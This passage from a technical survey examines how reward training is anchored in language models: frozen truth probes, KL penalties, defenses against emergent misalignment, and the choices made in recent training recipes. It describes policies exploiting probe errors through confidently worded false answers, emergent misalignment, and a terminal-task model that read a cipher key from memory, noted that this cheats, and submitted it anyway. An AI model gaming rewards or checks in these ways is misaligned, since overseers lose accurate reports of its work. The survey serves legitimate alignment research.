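Prasad and colleagues fitted four probes to the activations of Gemma 3 12B, using labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. Each probe was a small attention network, which can combine activations from several tokens. The first found factual claims in a text, and the second estimated whether a claim was false. The third scored attempts to correct a false claim, and the fourth scored attempts to retract one.

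The usual measure of such a probe is its AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A probe that guessed at random would have an AUC of 0.5. The probe for false claims reached 0.94 and the others 0.88.

During training, the model writes an answer and the first two probes flag a suspicious claim. The model then chooses to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a short passage to match. A frozen copy of the base model reads this passage, and the matching probe scores the copy's activations. The reward is this score multiplied by the copy's written ratings of whether the passage is legible and on topic. Another term keeps corrections and retractions at a ratio of about 60 to 40, because retracting is easier to learn.

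The student can raise its reward only by writing different text, because the frozen copy gives the same text the same score even if the student's activations change. Training therefore can't raise the reward through the second part of the reward gradient. Using the frozen copy also keeps the scores from shifting as the student's weights change, which could happen if the probes were applied to the student's own activations, even if training didn't differentiate through them.

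The headline result is a 58 percent reduction in false claims on 999 held-out prompts. This figure covers the trained model and the probes working together while it writes, with the probes choosing the best of 32 candidate interventions for each flagged claim. Out of every 100 false claims the original model would have made, the total breaks down as follows:

| What happens to the claims | Number |
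|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims on its own | 10 |
| Corrections in the text lead to fewer false claims later in the answer | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions resolve claims directly | 13 |
| False claims remain | 42 |

Only the first row measures the trained model without its monitoring system. Much of the remaining reduction doesn't require reward training. Prasad and colleagues report that inserting interventions into the untrained model's text gives a 24.9 percent reduction through the effect on later claims. The untrained model's total reduction is about 31 percent, so training and best-of-32 selection together add roughly 27 points.

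The model kept its scores on most standard benchmarks, though MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2. The KL divergence from the base model was 10 to 20 percent larger on false claims, where predictions should change more, than on supported ones, but the figures varied a great deal between training runs.

Gemini labeled the probes' training data and graded the final answers, using the same prompts and tools for both. Prasad and colleagues checked many of the grades by hand, but if Gemini consistently misjudged some kind of claim, the probes could learn the mistake and the evaluation could miss it.

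They also take the result as a sign that a model can change its behavior far more easily than its representations. The experiment doesn't test this, because changing the student's representations could not have raised the reward. A comparison run that applied the probes to the student's own activations would show how much the frozen copy contributed. The student's truth representation could also drift as a side effect of learning to write differently. RLFR guarantees only that the concept used for scoring stays fixed, whereas in Dreamer 4 the policy has to use the frozen representation.

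### What isolation leaves open

A frozen probe keeps making the same mistakes, and reward training can find them. Suppose a base model gives a true answer half the time, and the probe scores it 0.9. Once in a thousand times, the model gives a false answer in confident wording, which the probe scores 0.95. All its other answers score 0.2. Reward training without any penalty favors the false answer, even if the probe's representation of truth does not change.

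A KL penalty helps here because the misleading answer starts out rare. According to the formula for the best policy under such a penalty, a strength of 0.02 keeps the misleading answer to about 2 percent of responses, while a strength of 0.005 lets it reach 98 percent. Isolation keeps the reader from changing, while the penalty limits how far the model can shift toward responses the reader misjudges. Prasad and colleagues found no such evasion after 360 steps, but they acknowledge that further training might produce it.

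Dreamer's policies can exploit errors in the same way. In *When the World Model Lies* (Khassanov, 2026), a DreamerV3 agent trained on a maze task with very rare rewards imagined rewards 50 times higher than those it received. The actor could not change the world model, but it could still find actions whose consequences the model predicted wrongly. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher and covers a single kind of task, so it illustrates the danger without showing how common it is.

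A frozen concept also can't adapt to new situations. If a developer later trains the student on newer text, the frozen copy may score a correct statement about a recent event as false, and the reward would train the student to give the outdated answer. Text can also be unlike what the probes were trained on without containing new facts. In rare cases, repeated or severe interventions in the same answer pushed the output of Prasad and colleagues' model so far from normal text that it degenerated. Dreamer 4 is similarly limited because its imagined games start from recorded ones and its frozen transformer can't learn from anything the new policy does.

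DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 avoid this problem by continuing to train the world model on the agent's own experience, but the prediction loss alone can then change how the model represents a concept. The reward predictor can adapt to such changes because it keeps training on actual rewards, while a probe fitted once and then left unchanged can't.

Reward can also influence a continually learning world model through the data the policy collects. Suppose that whether a door is locked matters for prediction in 20 percent of the frames an agent sees. The policy then learns to avoid doors, and the share in new frames falls to 0.1 percent. Once such frames dominate the training data, the average curvature that holds the concept of a locked door in place is 200 times smaller. The policy has removed most of the reason to represent locks, even though no reward gradient has reached the world model.

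The prediction loss may not reveal such a change. Smolyanskiy (2026) trained a Dreamer-type world model on LunarLander, a simple landing game, and tested how well a planner could land with it at different points in training. The model's prediction error kept falling long after the planner's performance had collapsed. A concept could similarly lose its usefulness while the average error continues to fall.

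A developer can refit the probe as the world model changes, but the new labels have to come from outside the model. A game provides them automatically with every reward. For truth in a language model, they would come from people or from a strong grader with web search, and avoiding that cost was the reason for using probes. Refitting occasionally would probably still be much cheaper than grading every response, as long as the concept's representation changes slowly enough between refits.

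## What anchors cost in capability

An anchor that blocks harmful changes usually blocks some useful ones too, and running it takes memory and compute. The drawbacks fall into four kinds that need different measurements, although developers often speak of a single "alignment tax".

| Cost | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Lower reward at the end of training | Train with and without the anchor until neither run improves, then compare reward and accuracy on held-out problems |
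| Slower learning | Count the steps each run needs to reach the same score |
| Failure on unfamiliar tasks | Train on tasks that depart further and further from the base model's behavior |
| Memory and compute | Record GPU-hours, and the memory that a reference model or extra text takes up |

Most published comparisons stop after a fixed number of training steps. A capability gap at that point may mean that the anchored model would level off at a lower capability, or only that it is still improving.

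For a KL penalty and a pass-or-fail reward, the ceiling is easy to calculate. If the base model answers correctly with probability p₀, the best policy under a penalty of strength β answers correctly with probability

p = p₀ e^(1/β) / (p₀ e^(1/β) + 1 − p₀)

| Correct in the base model | Ceiling at β = 1 | Ceiling at β = 0.1 | Ceiling at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 99.6% | 100% |
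| 1 in a million | 0.0003% | 2.2% | 99.8% |

At β = 0.1, the penalty barely lowers accuracy if the base model's chance of a correct answer is well above 1 in 22,000, but keeps accuracy near zero if that chance is well below. Reward training would struggle with the bottom row even without a penalty, because the model would almost never write the answer that earns the reward. Supervised training supplies the answer, so it shows failures caused by the penalty more clearly.

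### Five defenses against the same misalignment

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of several anchors on the same tasks. Emergent misalignment, which BLOCK-EM also targeted, is bad behavior that spreads beyond the narrow task a model was trained on. For example, a model trained to write code with hidden security holes may suggest self-harm in response to an everyday lifestyle question. Companies that let customers fine-tune models through an API want to prevent this without making customers' training fail.

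The main experiments used supervised LoRA training to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 examples of insecure code, or of subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. The model then answered 24 unrelated open-ended prompts, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers for alignment and coherence. The model also answered held-out questions from its training domain, where misaligned answers count as a success because they show that it learned from its training data.

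The researchers compared five defenses:

- The KL penalty, with a strength of 0.1, holds the model near the original one's predictions on the training text.
- LDIFS penalizes changes in the activations, here at every fifth layer.
- Interleaving adds harmless instruction-following examples, equal to 5 percent of the training data.
- Preventive steering adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training and leaves it out afterwards. With that push already present, training has less reason to move the weights the same way.
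- Inoculation prompting does something similar in words, with a system prompt during training that tells the model it is an evil, malicious assistant.

These are averages over the four datasets:

| Training | Misaligned on unrelated questions | Incoherent on unrelated questions | Misaligned in the training domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
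| LDIFS | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Interleaving, random examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Interleaving, selected examples | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

The KL penalty prevented more than 90 percent of the emergent misalignment, but also nearly half of the learning the data was meant to produce. Other penalty strengths didn't avoid this tradeoff. At a strength of 0.03, the model learned almost everything (34.4 percent in the training domain), but 10.7 percent of its answers to unrelated questions were still misaligned. At 0.3, misalignment on those questions nearly disappeared, but learning in the training domain fell to only 4.5 percent.

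LDIFS barely changed misalignment or learning, even when Kaczér and colleagues varied its strength a hundredfold. A penalty that constrained the activations should have interfered with learning, so this one was probably too weak to matter. BLOCK-EM used penalty strengths in the thousands, although the two scales aren't directly comparable. The LDIFS result is therefore weak evidence against feature penalties in general.

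Each figure comes from a single run per dataset, so the small differences in the table could easily be noise.

### Choosing the interleaved examples

Adding more random examples reduced misalignment further but made the model less coherent. With 20 percent extra data, 30 percent of its answers to unrelated questions were incoherent. The researchers therefore selected examples by how differently aligned and misaligned models predict them. For each example they computed

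s = (L_mis − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε)

where L_aligned is the aligned model's average loss per token of the answer, L_mis is the same loss averaged over several deliberately misaligned models, and ε is a small constant that keeps very low losses from dominating the ranking. An answer with a loss of 0.8 under the aligned model and 1.2 under the misaligned ones scores about 0.5. An answer with losses of 1.0 and 1.05 scores about 0.05, and training on it would do little to discourage misalignment.

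In the toy model's terms, selection raises the curvature h along the harmful direction by filling the mix with texts where that direction matters. The misaligned models were trained on datasets other than the one under test, so the selection didn't require the customer's data.

Many of the top-ranked answers were refusals, which made the model less coherent on ordinary questions. The researchers filtered them out by looking for words such as "sorry" near the start. With 20 percent extra data, the filtered selection left 13 percent of answers incoherent and 0.5 percent misaligned, compared with 1.2 percent misaligned for random examples.

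The advantage was less clear in the 32-billion-parameter version of the model. With 5 percent extra data, 4.5 percent of answers were misaligned after filtered selection, 5.2 percent after random selection, and 11.3 percent after selection without the filter. Having the original model write the answers to randomly chosen prompts limited misalignment about as well as filtered or random selection, and only 1.8 percent of the resulting model's answers were incoherent, compared with more than 7 percent for those two methods.

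### Tasks that contradict the base model

Kaczér and colleagues built OpSwap, a set of arithmetic problems in which the operators change meaning, to test for a general resistance to learning. Normally (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 equals 10. If + and × swap meanings, it equals 8. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

| Training | Ordinary arithmetic | + and × swapped | − and ÷ swapped too | All four reassigned in a cycle |
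|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| No defense | 37.0 | 30.0 | 34.3 | 37.7 |
| KL penalty | 48.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| LDIFS | 36.0 | 29.4 | 34.9 | 37.7 |
| Preventive steering | 36.8 | 34.9 | 31.8 | 39.2 |
| Inoculation prompting | 35.9 | 34.6 | 33.9 | 38.4 |
| Interleaving, selected examples | 37.1 | 36.1 | 32.5 | 38.5 |

With the KL penalty, the model learned nothing about the new operators, while it scored higher than any other model on ordinary arithmetic.

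The score of zero is a little surprising. Suppose the original model gives a token of the new answer a probability of one in a million. Minimizing −log p + 0.1 × KL, with the KL taken from the trained model to the original, would raise that probability to p = 0.69. The model would then get five such tokens in a row right 15 percent of the time. So the balance between the two terms doesn't explain the score, at least if the code averages both over tokens in the same way. The model may have needed more than one pass through the data, or a weaker penalty. The published results cover one run at one penalty strength.

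The KL penalty did no harm on FoQA, a set of Faroese reading questions. The original model got none of the answers exactly right. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score to 41.6 percent, and fine-tuning with the penalty raised it to 44.6 percent. FoQA's answers are phrases from a supplied passage, so the original model may already have given them a reasonable probability and mainly needed to learn the expected form. OpSwap, by contrast, requires answers that the original model had learned to treat as wrong.

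FoQA is closer than OpSwap to what customers would ask for, since few want to redefine addition. But a company could run into OpSwap's problem if its internal programming language gave familiar symbols new meanings.

### The same defenses under reinforcement learning

In their one experiment with reward training, Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO for one pass over 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K and tested it on 100 others. They averaged the results over three runs.

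| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3% |
| GRPO, no defense | 90.7% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 87.7% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 78.3% |
| KL penalty, β = 1.0 | 61.3% |
| Preventive steering, strength 1 | 66.0% |
| Preventive steering, strength 5 | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 91.0% |
| Interleaving, 5% | 91.3% |
| Interleaving, 20% | 93.7% |

Preventive steering was among the best defenses in supervised training, but here it ruined learning. In supervised training the answers come from a dataset, while in reward training the steered model has to write them itself, and it can't learn from good answers it never produces. This difference can't fully explain the damage, because the evil prompt did none. Adding a vector to the activations may disrupt mathematical reasoning in a way that a prompt does not.

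The KL penalty reduced capability much more as β rose, but probably not just by lowering the best achievable performance. Right and wrong answers differed by up to 3.5 points of reward, and with that difference, the formula for the optimal policy gives a ceiling of 98 percent even at β = 1. GRPO changes the balance between reward and penalty by rescaling rewards within each group of responses, and up to 5 of the 9.5 available points depended on the answer's format. Still, training made only a single pass over 1,000 problems, so slower learning likely accounts for much of the gap. A longer run would show whether it does.

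Interleaving, which alternated batches of reward training with batches of supervised training, did not measurably reduce capability. The apparent gain of three points from 20 percent extra data isn't reliable, because the test had only 100 questions. The researchers also didn't check these models for emergent misalignment, so the experiment shows how each defense affects capability under reward training but not how well it prevents misalignment.

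### Memory and compute

With LoRA, the reference model is the trained model with its adapter switched off, so a KL penalty needs hardly any extra memory, though it does need another forward pass. Kaczér and colleagues call the overhead negligible, but they also estimate that training on an example takes nine times as much compute as a forward pass, so the extra pass would add about 11 percent.

If training updates all the weights, the developer has to keep a separate frozen copy. In 16-bit precision, the copy takes 14 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters and about 2 terabytes for one with a trillion. A penalty toward the policy that generated the current batch doesn't require this copy, because the software can save the token probabilities when it generates the text.

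Interleaving adds time in proportion to the extra text. The researchers estimate that scoring 10,000 candidate examples for the selected version would take about 0.7 GPU-hours, compared with 80 for the hundred fine-tuning runs that could use them. Replay can add much more time in reward training, as it did for InstructGPT.

### What developers of large models do

Several recent training recipes for reasoning and tool use don't penalize the model for moving away from a fixed reference model. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large open-weight model, describes removing the KL term from reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement". It doesn't compare runs with and without the term, so the size of any speedup is unclear.

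In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe the tradeoff more directly. They trained Qwen 3.5 9B on computer terminal tasks that often took more than 20 steps. Many runs collapsed after about 300 training steps. A small KL penalty made the collapse less severe but lowered the overall reward, though they give no figures for either effect. Their final recipe drops the KL penalty (β = 0) and relies on other stabilizers, including larger groups of responses per prompt and ignoring tokens whose probability differs too much between the generation and training software.

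Lambert, who worked on TMax, argues that the main danger in long tool-use tasks is now drift from the policy that generated the samples, not drift from the initial model. In pilot experiments for TMax, instabilities did not appear in tasks with fewer than five turns and grew after ten turns.

Moonshot AI's recipe fits this description. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives an objective that subtracts

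τ ( log( π(y) / π_old(y) ) )²

for each token, where π_old is the policy that generated the batch and τ sets the strength. Training also ignores the reward gradient for tokens whose log-ratio falls outside a fixed interval, which Moonshot found essential for stability in long tasks with many tool calls. Lambert reports that the later Kimi K3 has no reference policy either.

Other evidence favors keeping the KL penalty. The long run in *Scaling Up RL* kept its penalty and continued to improve with reference resets. The collapse without a KL term in *Target Policy Optimization* is weaker evidence, because those models started from random weights and had no base model to stay near. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an objective with β = 0 makes no reference to the base model and so can lead to catastrophic forgetting.

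GLM-5's developers did see abilities decline as they trained on one objective after another. They added a final stage in which the model writes responses and receives, for each token, an advantage of

log( π_teacher(y) / π(y) )

where the teacher is the checkpoint from the end of an earlier stage. On average, this minimizes the reverse KL from the teacher, so it applies much the same pull as a KL penalty with the estimate in the reward. The developers removed that pull while the model was learning from rewards and brought it back at the end, with newer models as the target. This can restore skills, but it doesn't return concept representations to their state in the base model.

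*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) proposes a compromise, a KL penalty toward a moving average of the model's own recent weights. In the toy model with c = 1, suppose the reference moves 1 percent of the way toward the current z after every step. After 2,500 steps, z reaches about 8.6, compared with 0.5 under a fixed reference and 25 with no anchor. z keeps growing at a third of the unanchored rate, so this anchor slows the drift but doesn't stop it.

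Developers who want the best scores therefore have good reason to choose anchors that move. There is less evidence for fixed penalties in long reasoning runs. TMax's milder collapse is one point in their favor, but it came with a lower reward.

### Why the cost depends on the target

A KL penalty depends on how much predictions change, whether or not the change is an improvement. Suppose a useful coordinate and a harmful one have the same curvature in the toy model, and the reward pushes both equally hard. A general penalty strong enough to keep the harmful coordinate below 1 also keeps the useful one below 1. The KL penalty that Elcock and colleagues tested had this effect on real behavior.

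A penalty on only the harmful coordinate would leave the useful one free to change. For example, Liu and colleagues' corridor reduced accuracy much less than a KL penalty with a similar effect. But this approach requires identifying the harmful coordinate first. A corridor against malice doesn't stop a truth representation from drifting, and BLOCK-EM showed that a targeted behavior can return through features outside the penalty.

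Selected interleaving falls between the two. Its loss applies to the model's whole output, so the developer doesn't have to find a direction in the activations, but does need examples of good behavior and models that already behave badly. It seems to offer the best trade-off in Kaczér and colleagues' comparison. For a concept such as truth, the equivalent would be to replay text that a model with a damaged truth representation predicts badly, though none of these studies tried this under reward training.

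### What a capability score leaves out

A model can keep or improve its scores while a concept loses its influence on the model's behavior. Reward training without a KL penalty raised TMax's 9-billion-parameter model from 21 to 33 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks. In one of those tasks, the trained model was supposed to break a cipher but instead read the secret key from the program's memory. It wrote that this solution "cheats" and needed fixing, but submitted it anyway.

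The model evidently still distinguished cheating from solving the problem, but that didn't determine what it did. The attempt scored zero, the same as an honest failure would have. Ivison and colleagues don't report a matching check of the original model, so the case doesn't show that reward training caused this behavior.

A low score doesn't show that a concept survived either. On OpSwap, the KL penalty kept the model's behavior close to the original, but no one probed its activations. Kaczér and colleagues measured only outputs, and the reports on GLM-5, Kimi and TMax give reward, speed and stability as the reasons for their choices. To compare the capability lost to an anchor with the anchor's benefit for concept representations, a developer would have to run capability tests, old and newly trained probes, and interventions on the same checkpoints.
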